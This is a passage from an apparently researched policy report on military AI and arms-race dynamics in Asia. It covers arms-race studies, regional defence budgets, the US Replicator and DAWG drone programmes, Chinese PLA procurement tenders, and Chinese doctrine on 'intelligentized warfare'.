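The South African case is weak evidence for the benefits of secrecy. South Africa's neighbours had no nuclear industry, so they probably could not have raced even if they had known everything about the programme. The programme was also not fully secret. The United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa because it suspected a weapons programme, and in 1977 Soviet satellites found a test site in the Kalahari desert, which South Africa abandoned under pressure from both superpowers.

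During the Second World War, American and British scientists knew that Germany could study nuclear fission, but secrecy kept them from knowing how far it had got. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic weapons. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

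The difference may be due to what each country kept secret. South Africa tried to hide that it had a nuclear weapons programme, which gave others less to react to. Germany's rivals knew enough to fear a programme but could not judge its progress. Military AI in Asia looks more like the German case, because governments in the region know that their rivals are working on it.

### Whether arms races lead to war

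The missile gap led to thousands of warheads but not to war. Political scientists have tested whether this is typical by comparing disputes that followed arms races with disputes that did not.

In 1979, Michael Wallace made the first large attempt to test whether disputes that follow arms races are more likely to become wars, using 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each pair of countries, he multiplied their yearly rates of growth in military spending and counted a score above 90 as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

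Critics found two main faults in Wallace's method. First, it multiplied the growth rates of two countries' military spending. Two countries each growing by 10% would score 100, but so would a pair growing by 50% and 2%, even though the second country was barely competing. Second, Wallace split large wars into pairs of countries. A war between four allies and three enemies could count as 12 wars, so the two world wars supplied much of his evidence.

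Paul Diehl's 1983 study counted a case as an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8% a year for three years. It also counted each dispute only once. Under these rules, the link between arms races and escalation almost disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried different combinations of measures and lists of disputes, and found a positive and significant link in all of them. The table includes one of these combinations, Diehl's measure applied to a larger set of disputes.

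| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

On these figures, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came first, though about three in four disputes that followed a race did not. The second figure may understate the risk of war, because Sample also found that many of the countries whose disputes passed peacefully after a race were at war with each other within five years.

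Mike Horn's findings on arms races and war depended on how long a race had to last to be counted. Morrow (1989) reports in *A Twist of Truth* that Horn's 1984 paper found at most nine wars after 15 six-year races and six after 13 twelve-year races. In later work, Horn found a significant link to war only for longer races. He reasoned that a long race is a sign of a lasting conflict, while a short one may accompany a dispute that never comes near war.

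Horn's explanation raises the question of whether arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if a leader attacked for fear of falling behind, and indirect if a build-up strengthened politicians who later rejected a compromise. It would be spurious if the same dispute caused both the arming and the war. India and Pakistan have armed against each other and fought over Kashmir, but they might have fought just as often with smaller armies. A good test would need equally bitter rivals that did not arm, but few exist.

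Wallace's choice of cases could also hide a benefit of arms build-ups. Morrow notes that Wallace studied only disputes serious enough to involve at least a threat of force. If a build-up made both sides so cautious that no such dispute arose, that build-up would not appear in the data.

For Asia, the most important question is whether the pattern holds between nuclear powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Sample found no increase in the risk of war from nuclear build-ups or from races between bitter rivals. If so, the pattern would not apply to several of the Asian pairs. But this is only limited reassurance, because there have been few nuclear rivals and one nuclear war would change the result.

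New weapons can also lead to war without a race, because a state may attack to stop its rival from getting them. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, find that this is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes in New Zealand that had bought European muskets attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that they did so partly to destroy these tribes before they could buy muskets too. The United States, by contrast, did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe think one reason was that American leaders expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did, so their misjudgement may have helped to keep the peace.

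Few advantages in military software would last long enough to justify such a war, except perhaps the ability to disarm a nuclear rival.

### Asia's build-up before AI

Asian states were buying advanced weapons long before they took an interest in AI. In 1996, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China later bought Russian destroyers and submarines and developed a ballistic missile that could hit a carrier. By about 2010 it also had more than 1,000 short-range missiles facing Taiwan. After a North Korean rocket flew over Japan in 1998, Japan began missile-defence research with the United States and launched its own spy satellites. In 2010 it decided to enlarge its submarine fleet from 16 to 22. China, India, Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia all bought Russian Sukhoi fighters.

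In 2014 the political scientists Adam Liff and John Ikenberry argued in the journal *International Security* that a security dilemma was an important driver of this competition. China's neighbours could see its forces growing but learned little from Beijing about what the forces were for, so they prepared for the worse possibilities. Chinese leaders could then read those preparations as an attempt to contain China. Liff and Ikenberry thought that some of the region's conflicts were real, since some states want the same islands, but that more openness and better ways to manage crises could reduce the competition that came from fear.

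The political scientist David Kang and other sceptics replied that countries in a race should be making sacrifices to win it. But military spending in East Asia had fallen by nearly half as a share of economic output since the end of the cold war. The sceptics argued that governments were buying better weapons mainly because they had become richer.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. An economy that grows by 7% a year for 20 years becomes almost four times as large. If the government cuts military spending from 3% to 2% of GDP over that period, it still ends up spending about two and a half times as much. The falling share suggests that the government is not very frightened, but its neighbours face a larger force.

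Neither measure shows what the money buys. Japan could expand its submarine fleet while its defense budget stayed at about 1% of economic output. Liff and Ikenberry therefore had the better method for finding competition between particular countries, while Kang's figures are good evidence against an all-out race. AI makes spending an even less reliable guide to what countries are acquiring, because an army can replace the software in its drones at a cost too small to show up in a national budget.

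Southeast Asia shows how hard it is to infer motives from arms purchases. In the early 1990s the Australian strategist Desmond Ball listed many reasons for the region's new weapons, including economic growth, prestige, corruption, eager foreign sellers and the need to patrol larger sea zones. He did not consider the buildup an arms race at the time. By about 2010 he saw signs of a naval arms race in Northeast Asia, where China, Japan and South Korea seemed to be responding to one another more directly.

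Richard Bitzinger, a specialist on Asian arms industries, concluded in 2010 that Southeast Asia was still not in an arms race, because its states were mostly not hostile enough to one another and bought too few weapons. Malaysia, for example, had ordered two submarines. But he warned that even small purchases could bring abilities new to the region, such as attacking ships from underwater, and make neighbours more suspicious.

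The pre-AI record thus supports the response claim more strongly in Northeast Asia than in Southeast Asia. It is of little use in assessing the uncertainty claim, because Liff and Ikenberry's argument concerned Chinese secrecy about both capabilities and intentions, and purchases alone do not show how much each kind of secrecy contributed.

### Why new weapons spread slowly

A government may want a new technology because it fears a rival, but its forces may not be able to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that the spread of military innovations depends on how much they cost and how much an organisation must change to adopt them.

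Cost matters most when a weapon is expensive and has no civilian use, because the armed forces must then bear the full cost. A force's ability to change is harder to measure. Horowitz looked at how narrowly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is. Age matters because old organisations build up rules and groups of officers that resist change.

Aircraft carriers required both money and organizational change. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but for most of the next two decades the air force, not the navy, controlled the planes. Many admirals also still saw carriers mainly as scouts for their battleships. Japan and the United States did more to make carriers the main striking force of a fleet, which most navies never tried to do.

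Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less change at first, because air forces could carry them on bombers. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires more change. The Provisional IRA, an old group with established methods, did not adopt it, while many younger groups did.

Horowitz's theory suggests that different kinds of military AI will spread at different speeds. Recognition software for a small drone is cheap, draws on civilian technology and requires little change to the rest of an army. Pakistan could copy such software from India, or buy it from China, fairly quickly. A decision-support system that links a whole force may need the army, navy and air force to share data, and senior officers to accept advice that conflicts with what their own staffs recommend. A rich country such as Japan could buy the computers long before its commanders changed how they work.

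States can also respond to a rival's weapon without copying it. China built missiles that threaten carriers years before it commissioned its first carrier in 2012. Adopting military AI is therefore only one possible response to a rival's use of it, and a state that cannot reorganise its forces to use AI may prefer to use jammers or decoys, or to rely on an ally.

The theory is better at predicting who will adopt a technology than when. An army's ability to change is also easier to judge after the army has succeeded or failed. For example, analysts could credit China's spending on experiments if it fielded a good AI command system, or blame an old and rigid hierarchy if the system failed.

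### The limits of the comparison

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. Their fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil have chosen not to race. Because each combination has only one case, readers cannot separate the effect of information from the other differences between, for example, South Africa and the space race. The missile gap also doesn't fit neatly into its assigned combination, because the United States wrongly believed it was behind.

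Scholars choose such cases knowing how they ended, and frightening episodes leave more records. When two rivals were unsure about each other and did nothing, there was no build-up to study and usually no commission of inquiry. A fair test of the claim that uncertainty drives build-ups would have to include those pairs.

The largest difference between missiles and AI is that missiles could be counted. The September 1961 estimate describes the Soviet launch complex at Yur'ya, which had eight launchers, its own rail line and large support buildings, and took at least two years to build. Once American satellites could photograph such places, analysts corrected a four-year error within months. They already knew how well the missile worked and needed only the number. With AI-equipped drones, it is harder to learn how well they work than how many there are.

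## Spending, procurement and fielded systems

For analysts of military AI, budgets, tenders and deliveries are the closest equivalent to missile counts. They can help test whether states are buying in response to one another, though they measure spending and hardware better than software quality.

### What a response would look like

If Indian patrol aircraft got software that finds submarines, and a year later Pakistan ordered decoys that imitate a submarine's noise, the order would be good evidence of a response, because it came after the Indian programme and the decoys have few other uses. The timing of an order for small quadcopters would mean much less, since armies worldwide have been buying them since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

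An attempt to counter a rival's system, as in this example, is easier to trace than an attempt to match it. Two armies that read the same reports from Ukraine and use similar suppliers may end up with similar drones even if neither is reacting to the other.

Rising military budgets are also evidence of arms racing, but only to the extent that economic growth, an ally's demands or worn-out equipment can't explain the increase. To test the uncertainty claim with this evidence, an analyst would need an event that changed what one side knew, such as a public test or a leak, and dated procurement orders from before and after it.

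### Military budgets

Military spending in Asia and Oceania reached $681 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026). That was 8.1% more than in 2024 after inflation, the biggest annual rise since 2009. The table gives the figures for the main states, with the United States for comparison.

| State | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Real change, 2024–25 | Real change, 2016–25 | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
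|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | −7.5% | 11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | 336 | 7.4% | 62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| India | 92.1 | 8.9% | 39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Japan | 62.2 | 9.7% | 61% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| South Korea | 47.8 | 2.6% | 30% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Australia | 35.3 | 3.0% | 18% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Taiwan | 18.2 | 14% | 59% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Pakistan | 11.9 | 11% | 19% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

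SIPRI leaves North Korea out of its regional total.

China and Japan have increased their military spending by almost the same percentage since 2016. China still spends the same share of its economic output on its military, so economic growth can account for nearly all of its increase. Japan's economy has grown little, but its government has raised the military's share by about half, to the highest level since 1958. Taiwan and South Korea have also raised their shares, while those of India, Pakistan and Australia have fallen. Only Japan, Taiwan and South Korea pass the test that David Kang applied to the region before AI, which was whether states were making sacrifices to compete.

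SIPRI links most of these increases to particular rivals. It attributes Japan's to concern about China and North Korea, South Korea's to the North's missiles, and Taiwan's to larger and more complex Chinese drills around the island. The link in timing is clearest in South Asia. After the conflict of May 2025, India's planned spending on military aircraft rose to 50% above the original budget, and Pakistan placed new orders for aircraft and missiles with China. But wars also use up equipment, so some of this money would have gone on replacements anyway.

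Allies, as well as enemies, can push up military spending. Taiwan's government promised to work towards spending 5% of GDP on defence by 2030 after President Trump called for 10%. AsiaNews' *Arms race* (2026) presents the SIPRI figures as a sign of strategic rivalry and of uncertainty about the American role in Asia. A government that doubts its ally will arm faster even if it knows exactly what its enemy has, so this mechanism differs from the one in the uncertainty claim.

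These totals contain almost no information about AI because SIPRI counts pay, pensions, fuel, weapons and research together and does not separate them by technology. American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, a change of tens of billions of dollars. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. That increase is about 0.1% of American military spending.

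Companies also pay for much of the technology before any army buys it. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* puts recent annual investment at $100 billion for Amazon, $85 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta. The total is more than five times South Korea's entire military spending. An army that adapts a commercial model benefits from this investment, but its own budget shows only the cost of adapting it.

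### Replicator and its successors

The best-documented autonomy programme in the region is American. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator Initiative, which aimed to field "multiple thousands" of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, reports that the first phase cost about $1 billion over two years. That is roughly 0.05 percent of American military spending over the same period.

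The first Replicator systems reached troops in May 2024. By November the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. A former official said the programme had delivered "hundreds" of systems by June 2025, with thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also cites a former official who said only hundreds were in the field by the deadline that summer. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified. Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether the programme met its goal on time.

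Technical faults explain part of the shortfall. Responsible Statecraft, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, describes systems that were unreliable, too expensive to buy in quantity, or still only concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, although Hicks and Sherman say the second group of purchases focused on such software.

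Replicator's other difficulty was funding. It had no budget line of its own at first, and Senate appropriators objected to new programmes outside the normal cycle. Congress then passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Hicks's staff had to find money in underspent accounts. Any theory that assumes governments promptly buy weapons in response to threats has to allow for such delays.

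The first purchase under a second phase, on defence against drones, came in January 2026. By then the first phase had moved to a new office within Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026), one senator said that DAWG would lead on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort called Drone Dominance would cover small ones. The Army's secretary has said that the service wants at least a million drones within two to three years.

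DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027, the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much and three times what Taiwan spends on its whole military. But only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The rest depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, and DAWG would have had up to five years to commit it.

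Congress was less enthusiastic. Republican leaders had already used reconciliation for defence in 2025, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that the resulting law put $4–8 billion into the kinds of systems Replicator had bought. In June 2026, however, Senate appropriators doubted that a second such bill would pass (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). Their own bill provides $3 billion more for DAWG through the regular budget (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). By August three of the four committees responsible had marked up the request (for their changes, see McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*), but their bills must still be enacted before the money can go into contracts.

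American units have a small fraction of the drones that officials have announced, and probably a small fraction of those they have ordered. Chinese planners can see the announcements and budget requests but not the classified delivery figures. If they plan for $54.6 billion worth of drones, they may be preparing for a force that Congress never funds.

### Chinese purchases seen through public tenders

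China publishes no budget for military AI, but units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) post online notices for many of the things they want to buy. Researchers have collected these notices, and much of this work comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined purchases from 2020 and found that AI made up about 1.9% of public PLA contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) looked at who won AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, covered the same two years but studied requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants before anyone has built it. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the data company Datenna, took the simpler approach of searching tenders for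 two Chinese words, one meaning "smart" and the other "intelligence".

| Study | What it drew on | Period | AI-related items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | More than 66,000 procurement records | 2020 | 343 contracts |
| Datenna | More than 850,000 procurement records | Since 2020 | 1,617 tenders |
| CSET, 2025 | Contract award notices | 2023–24 | 2,857 notices |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for proposals | 2023–24 | Thousands |

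CSET's two studies used different records, so the difference in the table between 343 contracts in one year and an average of about 1,430 notices a year can't be read as a fourfold rise. The choice of method also greatly affects the counts. Datenna's search covered more than twice as many years as CSET's 2025 study but found fewer items. A keyword search misses a target-recognition program if the notice doesn't use the keyword, and may include a "smart" warehouse that has nothing to do with combat.

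The notices also omit secret purchases, which probably include the most important systems. Counting notices ignores the value of each contract, so a cheap prototype counts as much as a fleet of drones. A request for proposals is evidence that an officer wanted a system, but it doesn't show that any unit received one. Nobody has published a Chinese figure even as vague as the "hundreds" of systems that American officials gave for Replicator.

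Despite these limits, the requests are evidence of what China's military wants AI for. According to CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"*, they cover every domain of war and include decision-support systems, tools that combine data from many sensors, facial recognition and software for making deepfakes. Many are for ways to detect American naval forces on and under the sea or to counter American satellites. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul take as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping.

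The PLA buys AI from a wide range of suppliers. CSET's 2025 study identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI contract, but only 338 that had won two or more. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts. CSET found that state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led, so the newcomers have not displaced the established arms industry.

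At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade did not show how many of these systems China has or how much of their behaviour is autonomous.

### Programmes in the rest of the region

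Taiwan has the largest drone plans for its size. In July 2025 its defence ministry invited bids for almost 50,000 drones, to be delivered over the following two years. In November President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion over eight years, part of which would buy some 200,000 drones. Most of these are small and meant for use against landing craft and troops, and remote pilots will fly many of them. The plans include little information on how many would keep attacking after jamming cut them off from their operators, a number that matters more for Taiwan's defence than the total.

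Japan's draft budget for fiscal 2026 set aside about ¥100 billion ($640 million), roughly 1% of the defence budget, for a network of air, surface and underwater drones called SHIELD. The network is meant to be protecting Japan's coasts by March 2028.

South Korea set up a drone command in September 2023, nine months after five North Korean drones crossed the border and southern forces failed to shoot any down. The command is one of Asia's clearest cases of a response to a rival, because it followed a specific event and dealt with the same kind of weapon. In 2025 the defence ministry announced plans to buy about 11,000 small training drones in 2026 so that ordinary conscripts could learn to fly them. North Korean state media twice showed Kim Jong Un inspecting drones with AI in 2025, but the North publishes no budgets or numbers for them.

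India's defence ministry earmarked 1 billion rupees a year for AI projects, roughly $12 million, or about 0.01% of its military spending. In October 2024 it agreed to buy 31 large MQ-9B drones from the United States for more than $3 billion. The drone order costs about 250 times the annual AI budget but may buy less AI, because the aircraft are remotely piloted and only some of their functions are automatic. Any estimate of India's military AI spending therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the drones. Pakistan has bought armed drones from China and Turkey, and its air force opened a centre for AI in 2020.

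Australia has ordered fewer and larger machines. In September 2025 its government committed A$1.7 billion over five years to Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine, and spoke of buying "dozens". In December it added A$1.4 billion for Ghost Bat, a jet that flies alongside piloted aircraft. The funding includes six operational Ghost Bats.

Nearly all these figures are for plans or orders. An army that has ordered 50,000 drones may receive them late, find that they fail under jamming, or lack the operators to fly them, as the Pentagon learned with a much smaller order. Comparing Taiwan's 50,000 drones with Australia's six Ghost Bats is also meaningless, because one Ghost Bat costs more than many small drones combined and does a different job.

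### Whether one programme followed another

There is a good case that Replicator was a response to China's military growth as a whole, including ships, missiles and aircraft. Hicks and Sherman name the PLA's rapid modernisation as the main reason for the programme, and American commanders in the Pacific had asked for such drones. This makes Replicator a natural programme to compare with China's purchases of autonomous systems, but Hicks and Sherman do not describe a Chinese drone swarm that the United States had to match. They also had to persuade Congress and the armed services to cooperate, which gave them an incentive to stress China.

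The evidence that China then followed Replicator is much weaker. Hicks and her staff publicised the programme's purpose and timetable to deter China, but kept its systems and numbers secret. Three days after the announcement, Chinese state television broadcast a segment on the programme that included a hologram of Hicks, and a year later it aired a half-hour special. Other Chinese commentary, however, called the plan "a fantasy".

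The PLA was also awarding AI contracts by 2020, long before Hicks's speech, and the aircraft in the 2025 parade probably took longer to develop than the two years since then. Replicator may have sped up adoption in China, but nobody has yet produced evidence that it did. CSET's records could provide a fair test, because they cover the eight months before the announcement and the 16 months after it. The test would compare monthly counts of requests for drone swarms and defences against them with requests for unrelated AI. Because Replicator's numbers were secret, the result would also be relevant to the claim about uncertainty.

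China's search for American submarines is a clearer case. The United States allocated $13.9 billion in 2025 to its Virginia-class attack submarines and $9.9 billion to the Columbia class, which will carry nuclear missiles. The PLA's requests for AI to find American submarines came after the US Navy began operating such vessels decades ago, and they have a specific target, so they meet both conditions for a response.

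However, China wants AI in this case because the United States has quiet submarines, not because it has AI. The requests support the broad claim that rivals arm against each other, but they are no evidence that countries adopt AI because their rivals do. Better American software would matter only if it made the submarines harder to find.

CSET urges Washington to respond to the Chinese requests by investing in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors. If the US Navy buys AI-controlled decoys and the PLA then orders software to recognize them, the two countries will be in a qualitative arms race under the sea. This could happen even if the Chinese prototypes don't work, because American analysts have read the requests, and a navy that relies on its submarines has strong reason not to wait to see which prototypes succeed.

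### Other reasons to buy

South Korea and Japan are short of soldiers. South Korea's forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to some 450,000 in 2025, largely because fewer young men reach the age of conscription. Japan's forces have regularly missed their recruitment targets. Both countries would have reason to want machines that replace sentries or crews even if China and North Korea had no AI. But India and Pakistan have plenty of young people and are buying drones too, so demography can't explain demand across Asia as a whole.

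China's military staffing problem is more about the quality of its officers than their number. CSET reports that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This gives China a domestic reason to adopt AI quickly, which would remain even if it could inspect every American program. Relying on these systems is also risky, because the officers who most need their advice may be the least able to tell when it is bad.

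The war in Ukraine probably explains the timing of most drone purchases. Russia, Ukraine and Iran were only beginning to expand production when Hicks announced Replicator. They now make tens of thousands of expendable systems a month, according to Hicks and Sherman. SIPRI describes Russia turning to large numbers of cheap weapons to hold down the cost of a war of attrition. Defence ministries across Asia could see these changes. But the war can't be the only source of demand, or countries with no serious rival would be buying as eagerly as Taiwan. The war explains why Taiwan ordered tens of thousands of drones in 2025 and not in 2015, but the threat from China is needed to explain such a large order by an island of 23 million people.

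Governments also use military orders to build industries. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* notes that China gives technology companies subsidies and tax incentives to adapt civilian products for military use. By 2023 the Chinese company DJI controlled almost all of the commercial market for small drones, and Hicks and Sherman hoped that Replicator would revive American and allied manufacturers. Washington wanted its own drone industry partly because it could not depend on a Chinese one in a war with China.

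Politics inside the armed forces has mostly slowed adoption. After 2010, the US Navy worked on a carrier-based drone to watch and strike distant targets, but ended up with a tanker that refuels piloted jets. Some analysts blamed officers who saw the original drone as a threat to established ways of fighting, though Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the final decision may have been wise. Robert Gates, as defence secretary, also struggled to interest Air Force leaders in the Predator and Reaper drones. These programmes would have moved faster if pressure from a rival were the only influence on them.

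Another explanation, and the simplest, is that armies buy AI because it has become good and easy to get. Evidence from China fits this well. The PLA advertises openly to commercial vendors and wants results within months. According to CSET, it has also sought American-designed chips and used language models trained on American hardware. An army that could get all this cheaply might do so with no rival in mind, much as armies bought computers and mobile phones.

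Rivalry between states explains some of their requests for military AI better than the technology's availability does. A force that was simply modernising would want software for logistics, maintenance and staff work, and would have no particular reason to look for American submarines. Domestic and technological causes do explain well why so many states are adopting AI in the same decade.

### The dispute over "arms race"

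Paul Scharre's first objection to the phrase "AI arms race", in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, is that AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank. Countries may compete to spread AI through their economies, and the winners may become stronger militarily, but the same is true of any technology that raises productivity. CEPA points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) adds that the phrase makes a source of general economic growth look like a contest one country must lose.

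In the full interview with Rodriguez, which 80,000 Hours published, Scharre also argued from spending. He said that academics define an arms race as above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries. Bloomberg had searched the Pentagon's budget and put AI's share at about 1%. "That's not even a priority", Scharre said, and he told officials who called AI their first priority to look at what they spend on the F-35 fighter. He also argued that what matters is which military learns to use AI, because a lead of six to 12 months among AI companies means little if the US military is five or ten years behind them in using the technology.

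Others object to the race metaphor because, as Lawfare notes, AI has no finish line. Some people who promote the metaphor also profit from it. Transformer traces how technology executives warned Congress about Chinese competitors while arguing against regulation, and how defence companies then used the same warning to seek a larger role for AI in the military.

Defenders of the phrase "AI arms race" can accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and still argue that China and the United States are racing to build particular military applications, such as software that finds submarines or drones that attack without a pilot. The engine is also a general-purpose technology, yet countries have raced to build tanks and bombers. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, uses the phrase more broadly, arguing that AI is reordering what determines military power.

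Defining arms races by spending also excludes most qualitative races. Suppose $50 million of new software makes each of 10,000 existing drones twice as likely to hit a ship. The enemy now faces the equivalent of 20,000 drones, but the software adds almost nothing to a budget of $954 billion. Any rival would want to respond to the drones, whatever they cost. Rodriguez reports that Scharre himself warns of a similar danger, an "arms race in speed" in which each side automates decisions because the other might, even if neither trusts its machines.

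Congress will determine whether Scharre's budget figures still hold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,073 billion in total. The committee's bill provides $6.2 billion of that, or about 0.6%, for drones and defences against them. This figure includes airframes and guns and omits the AI in other weapons, so it doesn't measure AI spending, but the share is of the same order of magnitude as Bloomberg's 1%. The bill also provides $14 billion for the F-35, more than twice the drone figure, so Scharre's comparison still holds too.

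The administration's own request is very different, and shows that American defence leaders are now trying to pay for autonomy as well as talking about it. The $54.6 billion for DAWG would be about 4% of the regular request and the proposed $350 billion reconciliation bill combined, and almost four times the committee's figure for the F-35. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems.

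A large budget alone would not meet Scharre's definition of an arms race, because competition with a particular rival must also drive the spending. China was the declared reason for Replicator's $1 billion. DAWG's $54.6 billion request followed four years of drone warfare in Ukraine, and came when the Pentagon also wanted autonomous weapons in Latin America, where Southern Command has set up its own autonomous warfare command. Some of DAWG's money would be a response to China, but the request doesn't show how much.

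## What governments and military experts say about their rivals

Budgets and contracts show what armed forces buy but rarely why. Governments and officers give their reasons in strategy papers, military journals and speeches, usually to an audience they want to persuade. If states adopt military AI in response to their rivals, governments and officers should cite a rival's AI as a reason for adopting it. If uncertainty about a rival's AI speeds up adoption, they should also cite that uncertainty as a reason to hurry.

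### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese officers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is central to weapons, information and command. They see it as the last of three overlapping stages of modernisation. A navy, for example, mechanises when it gets modern ships and "informatizes" when those ships share radar data digitally. It becomes intelligentized when software sorts the data, proposes targets and steers some of the weapons.

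In a speech to the Communist Party's congress in 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up this third stage. The idea then entered the 2019 defence white paper and the next five-year plan. But Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had still not published official guidance on how it would fight such a war, and that it keeps the term deliberately vague.

Military AI appeals to China partly because the United States is ahead in older kinds of weapons. Bresnick quotes Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of China's top military body, calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve", as a driver who is slower on the straight might pass on a bend. Yuan writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts still think this way, and that recent wars have strengthened their belief that AI can change how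 armies fight. This thinking is a response to American military strength as a whole, so a Chinese general could hold it even if the United States had no military AI.

The PLA also measures itself against the United States. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write that it wants to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century. Their study for the American research organisation RAND, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. Most of the articles discuss logistics or "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

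The Chinese government gives foreign readers a different account. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It attributes China's military AI to "global military revolution trends" and its own security needs. However, those trends consist largely of what other armed forces are doing, so the denial leaves room for a response to rivals. It also accuses "a certain country", clearly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", and commits China to preparing for worst-case scenarios.

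In its white paper on arms control, China argues that, on nuclear weapons, openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value at present. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that the white paper might disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's arsenal and strategic thinking, though he had never expected such detail. A promise not to race may reassure a government that already trusts Beijing, but an American planner cannot learn from it whether Chinese drones can find a ship through jamming.

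### What Chinese writers fear and doubt

Several Chinese writers fear that AI will make the United States more willing to use force. Shi Haiming, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and two co-authors argue that autonomous weapons would remove some of what now deters a "hegemonic country" from intervening in other regions. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, accuse Washington of extending AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to preserve its superiority. Other writers cited in the RAND study worry that an enemy could feed Chinese systems fake signals and maps, or attack the computing centres and power plants they depend on.

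Chinese experts also see weaknesses in their own military. Bresnick examined 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, and the other authors included defence-industry engineers and civilian academics. Most thought the United States was ahead. They complained that some military data existed only on paper, that Chinese sensors lagged behind the best foreign ones, and that the PLA had little combat data to train its software on because it had not fought a war for more than four decades.

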